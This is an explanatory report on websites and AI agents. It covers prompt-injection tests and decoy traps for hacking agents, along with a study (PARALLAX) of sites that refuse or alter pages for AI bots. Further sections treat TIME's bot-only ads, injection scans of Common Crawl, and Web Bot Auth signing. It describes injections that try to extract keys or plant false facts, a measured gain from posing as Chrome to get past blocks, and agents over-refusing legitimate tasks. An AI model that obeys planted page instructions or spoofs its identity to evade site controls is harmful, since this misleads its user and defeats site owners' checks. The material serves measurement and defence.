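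Agents that visit a site also run on many different models. On a benchmark of 14 models in April, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos Preview and up to 75.6% against Gemini models. Newer Gemini models may do better. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

These tests measure whether an agent follows instructions that conflict with its user's wishes. SPLX's false profile and résumé contained no such instructions, so a model that resisted every injection could still repeat the false information. Zychlinski's page is a borderline case because it presented the request for a key as a necessary step in the user's task.

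### Traps for hacking agents

The same weaknesses can help defenders. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), an early example by the LLMmap researchers, describes decoy services that use injected instructions to mislead agents as they attack a network. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) relied mainly on false information, and only one of their 15 techniques required an injection. They planted text in file names, logs, comments inside web pages and other places that agents read but people rarely do. Some of this text hid a machine's real weaknesses or described fake ones. Other text led the agent to a decoy that raised an alarm, or kept it searching for a password that didn't exist.

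Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested this on 11 practice machines with PentestGPT, a tool that uses a language model to look for ways into a computer. It ran on GPT-4o and attacked each machine three times with ten planted items and three times without. It never broke into a machine that had the planted items. The researchers describe this as a 100% success rate for the defense, but PentestGPT also failed every time on four of the machines without the items. It broke into each of the other seven at least once in three attempts when the items were absent.

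Agents that expect traps can avoid them, but they may also reject harmless information. When the researchers warned GPT-4o about the techniques, it fell for 1% of the traps instead of 84%, but it also rejected 94% of the harmless information, which left it unable to do its work. With a combination of several detectors, the agent fell for 14% of the traps and rejected 25% of the harmless information. At that rate, an agent that meets ten traps still has a 78% chance of falling for at least one.

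GPT-4o is an old model now, and newer agents may be harder to trap. *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injections, and that some attacking agents can skip machines they suspect are decoys. Even in Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' tests, adding an injection made most techniques less effective, often because the model noticed the manipulation. Injections may still work, though. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) refers to tests by the company Tracebit in which injections reduced the share of hostile agents that gained administrator rights from 57% to 5%.

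*Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare a system that uses deception with an equally well-secured one that doesn't. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the protection comes from the traps.

A defence on a public website also has to keep the site working for customers. *WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) leaves the real functions in place and adds links to a generated decoy site. In tests on 12 web applications with three AI tools that scan for security flaws, decoys made up 93% of the distinct pages that the scanners requested. This is good evidence that the scanners wasted effort, but the remaining 7% could still include a page with a serious flaw.

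### Hiding pictures from scrapers

*WebCloak* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) protects a site's pictures without recognising agents. It sends people and AI tools the same page, which they process differently. The code of a typical page is too long for many language models, so most AI scraping tools first use ordinary software to condense it. That software relies on standard labels for pictures and other elements. WebCloak replaces these labels with random ones that change each session, and a script in the browser restores the pictures for people. It also adds hidden text to mislead any model that gets past the random labels.

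Li and colleagues tested three AI scraping tools on 27 pages chosen because they were especially easy to scrape. The tools found an average of 88.7% of the images without WebCloak and none with it. On the full set of 237 pages, they found between 54% and 63% without WebCloak and again none with it. Even when the researchers explained the defence to the tools, no tool recovered more than 2%. The tools had to return each image's web address, so the test doesn't cover an agent that captures the screen.

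In a study with 35 people, more than 91% were as satisfied with the protected pages as with the originals. But on five test pages, the largest item on the page took 1.0 to 4.5 seconds longer to appear with protection, depending on the browser and computer.

WebCloak could also cause problems for blind people because it puts misleading text in the description attached to each picture, which screen readers read aloud. Depending on how the browser restores the page, a blind visitor might hear the misleading text or no description at all.

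### Cloudflare's maze for crawlers

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (March 2025) announced a decoy that any Cloudflare customer can switch on. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores a site owner's wishes, it adds hidden links that lead to a series of AI-generated pages. The crawler then uses time and computing power on those pages instead of the site's own content.

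Cloudflare preferred this to blocking because a blocked operator knows to change tactics. The maze also helps the company detect bots, since a person is very unlikely to follow hidden links four pages deep. The announcement gives no figures for how much scraping the maze prevents or how often it traps the wrong visitor.

The pages contain scientific material that is unrelated to the site but true, because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation. Cloudflare shows the links only to suspected scrapers and exempts verified crawlers.

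### When a defence harms someone else

These defences use similar techniques to attacks and differ from them mostly in whom they affect and how. A hacking agent has no permission to be on the network, and its operator has little claim to accurate information there. The users in SPLX's scenario had asked an honest question and received false accusations about a third person. Scrapers are a harder case, because some site owners object to visits that a scraper's operator considers legitimate.

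Cloudflare's maze affects a crawler only while it is on the defender's pages, but some traps for hacking agents can affect the attacker's own computer. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues led all three hacking tools they tested to run untrusted code on that computer, which could give the defender access to it. *Say Shibboleth* describes such counterattacks as a form of hacking back that is unsuitable for general use. The attacker may also be working from someone else's computer, and its owner would then suffer the damage.

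The traps can also affect harmless agents. If a company's administrator uses an AI agent to check the network for security flaws, the agent may read a planted note that a vulnerable machine has no known flaws and report that the machine is safe. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues put their text where it shouldn't confuse legitimate users, but an administrator's agent may read the same logs and comments as an attacker's agent. The company could give its own agents a list of the traps, but a customer's agent on a public site would have no such list. A shopper who asked an assistant to compare pictures of two products on a site with WebCloak might get no pictures, or a false explanation of why they were missing.

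Cloudflare's documentation page *AI Labyrinth* says that bots that respect a site's rules will ignore the maze, because its links carry a marker that tells crawlers not to follow them. An on-demand fetcher that opens only one page is also unlikely to enter the maze. A browsing agent could be more at risk if its harness reads links from the page's code, including links that aren't visible on screen. If Cloudflare mistook the agent for a scraper, the agent might follow a hidden link and give its user an answer based on irrelevant pages.

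One mistake could also shut a harmless agent out of many websites, because Cloudflare records the details of crawlers that enter the maze and uses them to protect all customers who block AI bots.

### Limiting the damage from a hostile page

Zychlinski advises developers to vary their agents' fingerprints so that sites can't single them out, and proposes protections for an agent that receives a hostile page anyway. One is for the harness to treat everything on the page as untrusted. It can remove hidden text, mark where the page's content begins and ends, and remind the model not to follow instructions in that content. Removing hidden text does little against cloaking, because an attacker doesn't need to hide text on a page that people never receive.

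Markers and reminders had only a modest effect when Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave them to hacking agents running on GPT-4o. The success rate of traps with injected instructions fell from 70% to 61% with markers and to 56% with reminders. The success rate of traps without injections rose from 63% to 70% with markers and to 72% with reminders. A simpler hacking agent refused 88% of the time with reminders and 73% with markers, often when its task was legitimate. A separate filter from Meta wrongly flagged 29% of harmless inputs.

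Better models have probably done more than these extra safeguards to stop attacks. When the models operated a computer through its screen, the safeguards lowered attackers' success rate against Opus 4.6 over 200 attempts by about a quarter, while a single attempt was about 40 times less likely to succeed against Mythos Preview than against Opus 4.6.

Zychlinski also suggests separating planning from reading. One model decides what to do and has access to the user's data, but never sees the page. Another model reads the page and has few powers. It returns only specific information, such as a price or a date, so that instructions on the page don't reach the planner. Zychlinski didn't test this design, and it would be awkward for many browsing tasks because the agent often can't choose its next step until it knows what is on the page.

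The hacking tools in Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' experiments divided the work among separate models: one summarised what the tool had found, another chose the next step, and a third wrote the commands. But the summaries were free text, and false information passed through them into the tool's notes and affected its later decisions. The tools' developers had divided the work to manage complex tasks, not for security, so this isn't a test of Zychlinski's proposal. It does suggest that separate models offer little protection without a restriction on what passes between them.

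Developers can also limit what an agent can access or do. The security company Acalvio lists several such controls from the guidance of OWASP, a software security organisation. They include giving an agent only the access its task requires, restricting its tools, and asking a person to approve important actions. These controls can work even if the model treats everything on the page as true. In Zychlinski's test, for example, Cursor could not have given away the key without being able to read it.

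There is little direct evidence that such limits work. Attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in the restricted coding environment but often did when it operated a computer through its screen. This suggests that restrictions may help, but the two settings differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate their effect. Restrictions also make an agent less useful, since one that can't use a payment card can't buy a flight. Requiring the user's approval lets the agent keep such powers, but the user has to understand the request. A request to log in to a documentation site could seem routine unless the harness showed that the agent was about to send a private key.

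None of these measures would have corrected the ranking of SPLX's job applicants, because the altered résumé contained false information and no request for a forbidden action. SPLX recommends checking what an AI tool retrieves against an authoritative source. Comparing the altered résumé with the one people saw would have exposed the changes. Zychlinski suggests that security services send decoy agents to websites and raise an alarm when a site tries to obtain data it shouldn't have. A decoy could catch a page designed to obtain a secret key, but it would have no obvious way to recognise a false résumé.

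## What live websites serve to agents

Chen and colleagues studied popular websites, whereas the researchers in the earlier experiments had built their own. In October 2026 they requested the same pages under many names and compared the responses. About one site in five refused their program when it identified itself as ChatGPT-User but served it when it identified itself as Chrome. Far fewer sites changed their text for AI visitors, and only four added text addressed to AI systems that they didn't send to browsers.

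### How PARALLAX compares pages

Chen and colleagues call their measuring system PARALLAX. Its main test uses one simple fetching program and changes the name in the User-Agent string from one request to the next. It uses the names of eight AI bots, two search crawlers, two automation tools, the Firefox browser and an invented research bot. Another request uses Chrome's name but asks for a plain-text version of the page.

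PARALLAX requests each page as Chrome, then under all the other identities in random order, and then as Chrome again. It adds a third Chrome request at a random point in between. The sequence takes a minute or two.

Like the earlier cloaking studies, PARALLAX discounts a page's ordinary variation, which it measures between the first and last Chrome copies. To compare two copies, it divides their text into overlapping runs of five words and calculates

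difference = 1 − (runs found in both copies ÷ runs found in either copy).

It then compares the agent's copy with whichever Chrome copy is more similar:

displacement = difference(agent, nearer Chrome copy) − difference(first Chrome copy, last Chrome copy).

Suppose the two Chrome copies differ by 0.10. If the agent's copy differs from the nearer one by 0.12, the displacement is 0.02. That is below the threshold of 0.05, so the page counts as unaltered. If the agent's copy differed by 0.40 instead, the displacement would be 0.30 and the page would count as altered.

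One new sentence on a long page barely changes the displacement score, so PARALLAX also counts the words in sentences that neither Chrome copy contains, then subtracts the number of words one Chrome copy typically adds to the other. It flags the page if either measure is too high. The researchers tested this on 1,480 pages of their own, most of which they had altered for AI visitors only. PARALLAX found 97% of the alterations and flagged none of the unaltered pages. With displacement alone, it would have found 25%.

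The third Chrome request measures false alarms, because a site has no reason to treat it differently from the other two. PARALLAX flagged the text of that copy as altered on 0.9% of sites. Simply comparing each copy with the first Chrome copy would have flagged 7.7% to 8.9% of sites for requests under AI names, only slightly more than for the third Chrome request.

Refusals are easier to identify. PARALLAX counts a refusal when the visitor receives an error, a challenge or block page, or no answer within 25 seconds, while all three Chrome requests succeed. It checks each site's homepage and up to two pages linked from it, and counts the site as refusing if any of those pages does.

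The researchers repeated parts of the test on a sample of sites, using different software and networks. In addition to the original fetching program, they used Chromium without a visible window and a full Chromium browser. They also connected through a home connection and a data centre in Australia, as well as their university's network. They changed either the software or the network at a time to separate the effect of the visitor's name from the effects of its software and address.

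### How often sites refuse AI names

Chen and colleagues began with the 10,000 highest-ranked domains on the Tranco list, a public ranking of popular websites. Excluding domains that don't serve ordinary pages and duplicate national versions of the same site left 4,705 distinct sites. The table shows how those sites treated some of the names when the requests came from the university.

| Name the visitor gave | Sites that refused | Sites that altered the text |
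|---|---|---|
| Chrome (third request) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| python-requests, a programming tool | 23.1% | 2.6% |

Sites rarely refused the Firefox name, so a change of name alone seldom causes a refusal. Some sites refuse anything that calls itself a bot, but the invented bot was refused only about a quarter as often as ChatGPT-User, so most refusals of ChatGPT-User depend on sites recognizing the name. Sites refused Googlebot and python-requests about as often as ChatGPT-User, so this also happens with familiar names that don't belong to AI bots.

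When the researchers requested the flagged pages again four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred. The refusal rates may be slightly too low, because the comparison excludes sites that also refuse Chrome.

Sites refused on-demand fetchers less often when requests came from the home connection (13.4% to 16.0%) or the Australian data centre (6.6% to 11.9%). These figures cover only homepages, so checking fewer pages per site may explain part of the drop. On a sample of sites tested the same way from both places, refusal rates were three to four percentage points lower from the home connection. The order of the names by refusal rate was nearly the same from every location, but the rates themselves could differ in other countries, particularly as the university and the home connection were in the same country.

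Less popular sites were less likely to refuse the on-demand fetchers that assistants use to open pages for users. In a sample of 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and one million, 7.8% to 10.9% refused these fetchers, while 19.7% to 22.1% refused the training crawlers.

Few site owners appear to have singled out on-demand fetchers, which visit pages for a user. Of the popular sites, 1,522 refused at least one of the eight AI names. Nearly half of those refused all eight, 350 refused only training crawlers, and 16 refused only on-demand fetchers.

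The type of site also matters, as the next table shows. A language model sorted the sites by type based on their homepages, and some groups are small. The travel group, for example, has only 83 sites.

| Type of site | Refused on-demand fetchers | Refused training crawlers | Refused "Googlebot" | Refused the invented bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 36.9% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 18.1% |
| Online shops | 29.3% | 32.1% | 32.0% | 11.8% |
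| Government | 26.3% | 30.6% | 33.7% | 11.5% |
| News | 21.7% | 28.0% | 17.6% | 5.5% |
| Adult | 20.6% | 39.5% | 17.5% | 0.8% |
| Software and documentation | 11.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 3.4% |

News and adult sites refused training crawlers much more often than they refused Googlebot, which suggests that they object to AI training specifically. Travel sites refused every automated name at a high rate, so they probably use general bot controls. Some travel companies do have a policy on AI agents. *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that United Airlines has rewritten its contract to bar them from buying tickets.

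### Who refuses, and why

The intermediaries Cloudflare and Akamai handled traffic for 49% of the sites, and those sites accounted for 75% of the refusals. Most of those refusals carried the intermediary's own block or challenge page, so the intermediary enforced the rule, although the site's owner may have chosen it.

Among sites behind Akamai, 32% refused the invented bot and 45% refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests they block bots in general. Among sites behind Cloudflare, only 0.9% refused the invented bot but 27% refused ChatGPT-User, so the rule there seems to list particular bots by name. Among less popular sites behind Cloudflare, 25% refused GPTBot and 9% refused ChatGPT-User. Chen and colleagues think this reflects a default rule against training crawlers.

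Most refusals were standard "forbidden" errors. In 3.9% of cases, the site instead returned an error code meaning that payment is required.

A site's robots.txt file often did not match what the site served to agents. Of the refusals of on-demand fetchers, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow the fetcher, and 62% of the sites that disallowed a fetcher served it anyway.

Site owners may not be concealing their policy, because many of the refusals seem to follow a kind of rule that a robots.txt file cannot express, such as "admit Claude-User only from Anthropic's addresses". None of the researchers' connections used an address that an AI company publishes, so a site that checked addresses would have treated their program as an impostor.

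Chen and colleagues tested how sites treat a genuine fetcher by having Anthropic's try to retrieve 326 pages. This fetcher uses the name Claude-User and connects from Anthropic's published addresses. Sites had refused to serve 180 of these pages to the researchers' program when it used the same name. The genuine fetcher received 77% of those 180. It skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and sites blocked it on only 2%.

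This is good evidence that most refusals of "Claude-User" were meant for impostors. The refusals of the false Googlebot support this, since few popular sites would want to block Google's real crawler. But Anthropic's fetcher also uses different software from the researchers' program, so the address may not explain the whole difference. The test also covered only one company, so OpenAI's and Perplexity's fetchers could be refused more or less often.

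A developer without a published list of addresses can't benefit from such checks. The figures for the invented bot may be the most relevant to a small company's agent that uses its own name. Most sites behind Cloudflare would admit it, but about a third of those behind Akamai would not. If the agent became well known, sites might start to refuse it by name, as they do ChatGPT-User, unless it could prove its identity some other way, such as by signing its requests.

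### The spoofing dividend

An agent that meets a refusal could try again under the name of an ordinary browser. Chen and colleagues call the share of refusals that this would remove the spoofing dividend:

spoofing dividend = refusals that disappear under Chrome's name ÷ all refusals under the AI name.

For this calculation, they counted a refusal whenever a site turned the visitor away but served a full Chrome browser on the university network. The fetching program's dividend, meaning the share of its refusals as an AI bot that it would have avoided by claiming to be Chrome, was 61% on the university network and 69% on the home connection.

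The other 31 to 39 sites refused the program under either name. They may have detected that it wasn't a real browser, for instance by sending a challenge that requires running scripts. Of the sites that served the full browser, 10.4% refused the fetching program even when it identified itself as Chrome.

A full browser loses even more access by declaring an AI name. Of the sites that served the researchers' Chromium browser when it identified as Chrome, 19.3% refused it when it identified as ChatGPT-User and 24.8% when it identified as GPTBot. Only the name had changed, so all of these refusals depended on it.

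A statistical model that included the name, software and network together gave similar results. An AI name raised the probability of refusal by 8.3 to 18.1 percentage points compared with Chrome's name. Using the fetching program or the windowless browser instead of the full browser raised it by 3.3 to 4.4 points.

The dividend concerns visitors that can't prove who they are. Sites already served Anthropic's real fetcher most of the pages they refused its imitator, so the real fetcher would gain much less by posing as Chrome. The calculation also covers only loading a page. If an agent posing as Chrome went on to fill in forms, sites could still detect it by how it typed and moved the pointer. Chen and colleagues present the dividend as a penalty for honesty that better verification should remove, not as advice to pose as a browser.

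### How often sites alter the page

Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites altered their text for the AI bots, but 2.9% also did so for the invented bot. Only the difference, 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, was specific to AI names.

Sites that altered their pages for all bots typically sent a shorter or simpler version to any visitor that wasn't a browser. Some of the AI-specific changes were probably helpful. Many modern pages arrive nearly empty, and scripts then build them in the browser. AI crawlers generally don't run scripts, so some sites send them a finished page. Between 0.2% and 0.6% of sites did this for visitors using an AI bot's name, compared with 0.1% for the invented bot.

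Chen and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect what an agent tells its user. Six openly available language models each summarised pages and answered a question about what the site offers, working once from the bot's copy and twice from Chrome copies. Another model judged whether the answers differed in a way that mattered to the user. Two Chrome copies of the same page led to materially different answers in up to 25% of cases, so the researchers subtracted this rate from the results.

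| What the bot received | Extra cases in which the answer changed materially |
|---|---|
| A refusal | 83 to 100 percentage points |
| Part of the page | 61 to 78 points |
| Different text | 31 to 60 points |

The refusal result is unsurprising, because a model that receives only a block page has nothing to summarise. A real assistant might look for the information elsewhere or tell the user that the site refused access. The results for altered pages are more worrying, because the agent would have no reason to suspect a problem. A second judge from another company agreed with the first on 88% of comparisons.

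PARALLAX could have missed some alterations. It compares only text, so it would not detect a different picture. In the researchers' own test, it found only 42% of the smallest cuts. It also never searched a site, logged in or opened a shopping cart, so these figures would not include an airline that left flights out of an agent's search results or showed it higher fares.

### Advertisements for AI readers at TIME

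To find text addressed to AI systems, the researchers had a language model flag suspicious passages and then checked them by hand. The model flagged 177 sites, but most of the passages were block notices or requests to sign in. Only four sites included text addressed to AI systems in the copy they served to AI bots but not in the copy they served to the browser. Two of these served documentation for coding agents, and one put an introduction for AI readers before its documentation.

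The fourth was a major news publisher. On all three pages that PARALLAX checked, every AI bot received a bank's sponsored text, while browsers and Googlebot received the page without it. Chen and colleagues don't name the publisher, but they link the case to a published report about TIME magazine.

TIME had discussed the arrangement openly. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* (30 July 2026), the magazine began in June to convert its pages to Markdown, a plain-text format that AI systems read easily, and then sold advertising space in that version. Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were among the first buyers. Each ad is a set of questions and answers about the advertiser, labelled "sponsored content". The advertising company Mobian produces the ads. Its chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, argued that influencing an agent may matter more than influencing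 a person, because a change in what ChatGPT says could reach all its users.

In *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, the software developer Schmalbach (2026) requested one TIME article repeatedly from the same computer, changing only the User-Agent string. Requests under the names of Chrome, Safari and Googlebot returned a page of about 303 kilobytes, while those under the names of ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and OAI-SearchBot returned 13 kilobytes of Markdown. That article had no ad, but TIME's list of the best inventions of 2025 contained a long series of questions and answers about Ally Bank when requested under ClaudeBot's name. The page that people see did not mention the bank.

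*How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* (Lane, 2026) reports a separate test in which about a quarter of the Markdown pages contained ads. The ads appeared between the headline and the article and made up 41% to 70% of the page, so on most of those pages an AI system would have received more advertising than journalism.

The two tests also show how easily an outsider can misread a site's policy. In Schmalbach's test, TIME appeared to refuse GPTBot and ChatGPT-User. Lane first got the same result with the download tool curl, but when a Python program sent the same bot names, TIME returned the page with its ads. Lane concluded that the refusals depended on curl's TLS handshake, not on a decision by TIME to exclude those bots.

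PARALLAX might have a similar problem, because its program used Chrome's handshake whatever name it gave. A site that compared this handshake with the real ChatGPT-User's could have detected the mismatch. The mismatch can't fully explain the refusals, since sites mostly admitted the same program when it identified itself as Firefox or the invented bot. But it is another reason a company's own fetcher may meet fewer refusals than the researchers did.

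TIME's ads could mislead people if AI systems drop the "sponsored content" label. AI search systems often divide a page into passages and retrieve only the most relevant ones. Lane points out that a passage from the middle of an ad would carry TIME's web address but not the label. Fast Company Middle East adds that no settled standard requires AI systems to keep such a label or show it to users. A person who asks which online bank to use could then receive Ally's marketing presented as TIME's reporting.

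*Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* (Guaglione, 2026) reported on 11 August that Perplexity, despite its licensing agreement with TIME, had called the ads deceptive and blocked them from influencing its search index. Perplexity also warned that publishers who use such ads risk a lower ranking in the index. TIME did not change its position, and its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, replied in The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) that the format was "the most transparent and cleanest way" to present the information to an AI crawler.

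Howard's defence holds for the crawler, which receives a clearly labelled ad, but not for the person who asked the question, who sees neither the ad nor the label unless the AI company passes them on. Digiday noted at the launch that nobody knew whether language models treat such ads differently from articles. Mobian tracks the ads' effect by asking AI search engines the same questions. If the ads work, other publishers have a reason to copy them. Digiday reports that TIME was already preparing more. If AI companies follow Perplexity, publishers that carry the ads could instead lose traffic.

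### Text that sites publish openly for AI

Most text for AI readers is open to anyone, and TIME is an exception. PARALLAX searched the pages sent to AI bots for phrases typical of such text, such as statements addressed to an assistant, and found them on 77 sites. All but one sent the same text to browsers.

Sites also put such text in a file called llms.txt, which gives guidance to language models as robots.txt gives rules to crawlers. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page to Chrome, 17% had one. Only about 70 of these sites used the file to influence the model's judgement, by telling it how to describe the site, which of the site's pages to prefer over other sources, or which of its products to recommend.

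To test whether this works, Chen and colleagues took 66 such requests and wrote 118 relevant questions with the help of a language model. Six models answered each question from the site's homepage and llms.txt file, once with the request in the file and once without it. On average, 56.9% of answers agreed with the request when it was present and 50.0% when it was absent, a difference of 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 11).

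The researchers repeated the test with a system prompt warning the models that the retrieved text was untrusted. Agreement fell to 53.5% with the request and 46.8% without it, so the request's effect was almost unchanged at 6.7 points. The warning seems to have made the models more sceptical of the site overall without making them ignore its request.

The effect is small, and half of the answers would have suited the site anyway. The models tested were open, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models might respond differently. The test also gave them the file, whereas an agent on the live web would first have to fetch it. Still, a request to recommend a certain product is much milder than an injection meant to make an agent abandon its task, and a defence designed for injections had no effect on it. Chen and colleagues suggest that an AI service should tell its users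 what a site has asked it to do.

### Scans for injected instructions

Two groups have searched far more pages for outright injections, both using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The larger published count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which covered 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025. The researchers searched for 3,963 typical phrases, then checked the matches because many pages quote injections only to explain them. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about eight per million), which belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts.

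The true number is probably higher, since the search could find only wording that resembled the list. The researchers found another 3,300 injections through two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet. The next table shows the aims of the combined set. Injections with more than one aim appear in more than one row.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
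| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Change the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections look more like protests or defences by site owners than attacks on an agent's user. In the archive, site operators placed 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that others had posted on the site, such as job advertisements, and most of the rest were in users' comments. The wording was repetitive, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the combined set.

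About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as code comments. For site owners who want to address only machines, hiding text this way is easier than cloaking, although anyone who inspects the page's code can find it.

The injections rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing them. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept more of its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%, perhaps because the models could tell that the instructions weren't part of the main text.

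Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. Its researchers filtered the archive for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the purpose of each match and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and requests that AI systems stay away. On one site, they found an attempt to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files were simple and seemed to come from individuals experimenting.

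However, Google found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 one. It gave no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker and attackers can use AI themselves.

Common Crawl collects each page under its own crawler's name, CCBot, so neither scan would find an injection that a site shows only to ChatGPT-User. PARALLAX would probably detect such a site if the site recognized agents by name, and Chen and colleagues report no hostile example among the popular sites. But attackers are more likely to use obscure sites, since popular ones have a reputation to lose.

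PARALLAX would also miss a hostile page that a site showed only to visitors from an AI company's published IP addresses or to visitors that behave like agents. AI companies could look for sites that check addresses if they ran the same comparison from their own networks, which Chen and colleagues estimate would take an afternoon. To find sites that respond to how a visitor behaves, they would have to send agents that search, fill in forms and go through a checkout.

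## How an agent can prove who operates it

Chen and colleagues found that sites served Anthropic's real fetcher 77% of the pages they had refused to an imitator using the same name, so an agent can gain a lot by proving its identity. For years, the usual proof was the visitor's network address. Since 2025, some AI companies have also signed their agents' requests with a cryptographic key, using an emerging standard called Web Bot Auth.

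### Addresses and lists of known bots

Cloudflare's documentation describes two ways to check an IP address. A site can compare the address with the operator's published list, or it can use reverse DNS, which means looking up the domain name registered for the address and checking that the name belongs to the operator. Whoever controls an address can register any name for it, so a careful site also checks that the name resolves to the same address.

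Both checks suit an operator with its own fixed addresses, such as Google. A small developer usually rents computers from a cloud company, and another customer may have the same address next month. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth, points out that the cloud company lists such addresses as its own and that little ties them to the developer. The developer could buy a block of addresses, but this is expensive and slow and takes specialist knowledge. The block may also come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

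Several companies may use one IP address at the same time, as Cloudflare noted when it proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. If a developer publishes a shared address to identify its bots, other companies' bots that use the address will also pass the check.

Neither check works for agents on users' own machines, because a developer can't publish the home addresses of all its users.

Cloudflare and other intermediaries spare sites some of this work by keeping lists of bots they have verified. To join Cloudflare's list, operators must apply and comply with its policy. According to Agent Community, their bots also need a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes bots that become inactive. A new or rarely used agent may therefore fail to qualify even if it behaves well.

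An operator could instead agree on a password with each site. That works between business partners, but a browsing agent may visit any site its user names, and its operator can't arrange passwords with every site in advance.

### Signing each request

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to produce one.

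1. The operator publishes its public key at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. When the agent requests the airline's fares page, its software assembles a short text. The text contains the airline's domain, the web address that leads to the operator's key, the time of signing, an expiry time, a code that identifies the key, and a label for Web Bot Auth.
3. The software computes a signature from this text and the private key, and sends it with the request in three extra headers.
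4. The airline, or the intermediary in front of it, fetches the public key from the operator's domain unless it already has a copy.
5. It reassembles the text from the request, checks the signature against it, and checks that the signature has not expired.
6. The airline decides whether to admit the agent.

In symbols, the agent computes

signature = Sign(private key, text)

and the airline computes

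Verify(public key, text, signature),

which gives either "valid" or "invalid". If anyone changes a signed part of the request on the way, the result is "invalid".

The User-Agent string can then still name the browser. Some sites adapt their pages to the browser named there, so an agent that runs in Chrome has a reason to keep Chrome's name in the string. The ChatGPT agent whose headers Willison printed kept it.

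The signing method comes from RFC 9421, a general standard published in February 2024 for signing web requests. Web Bot Auth adds rules for bots, such as where to publish the key. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted Web Bot Auth as a working group draft on 1 September 2026. Companies had by then used it for more than a year. Its details may still change.

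### Copied signatures and stolen keys

The signature has to cover the airline's domain so that it fails on any other site. Otherwise, a site could copy the signature from a visiting agent's request and use it to pose as that agent elsewhere.

If a signature covers only the site's domain, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a request for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether a signature has been used before. The agent can also sign the exact page address, so that the signature works only for that page. Neither measure covers the contents of a form. For the signature to cover a passenger's name and card number, the agent has to add a digest, a short code computed from the form, and sign that as well. The draft leaves this optional.

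An attacker could also impersonate any operator if a site stores keys without recording where they came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on its own domain and visits the airline once, so that the airline stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives OpenAI's domain as the key's location. If the airline looks up the key by its code alone, it finds the stored copy, the signature passes, and the airline mistakes the attacker for ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't detect this, because the airline would never contact its domain. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to store each key with the address it came from.

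If someone steals an operator's private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its domain, but it has no way to alert the sites that hold a copy. Those sites keep accepting the stolen key until they next refresh their copies. In the draft's sample directory, a copy stays valid for a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the signer holds a key published at a particular web address. The airline has to find out separately who runs that address. It may know that chatgpt.com belongs to OpenAI, but anyone can register a domain, publish a key there and sign requests correctly. An operator with a bad reputation can start again under another domain. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

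A signature doesn't show whether an agent is benign. Browserbase, which provides browsers for AI agents, nevertheless announced that Web Bot Auth would let it assert the "good intentions" of its customers' agents. Browserbase could vet its customers and refuse the bad ones, but a site would then be relying on that vetting, because the signature would only show that the visit came through Browserbase. Even a well-meaning customer's agent can follow an injected instruction, and its requests would still carry valid signatures.

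The signature doesn't identify the user or the model either. Amazon's AgentCore, a service on which companies run their agents, signs its customers' browser traffic with a shared key, so the airline can't use the signature to tell one company's agent from another's. Amazon plans to give its customers separate keys. An operator can also change the model behind an agent without changing the key.

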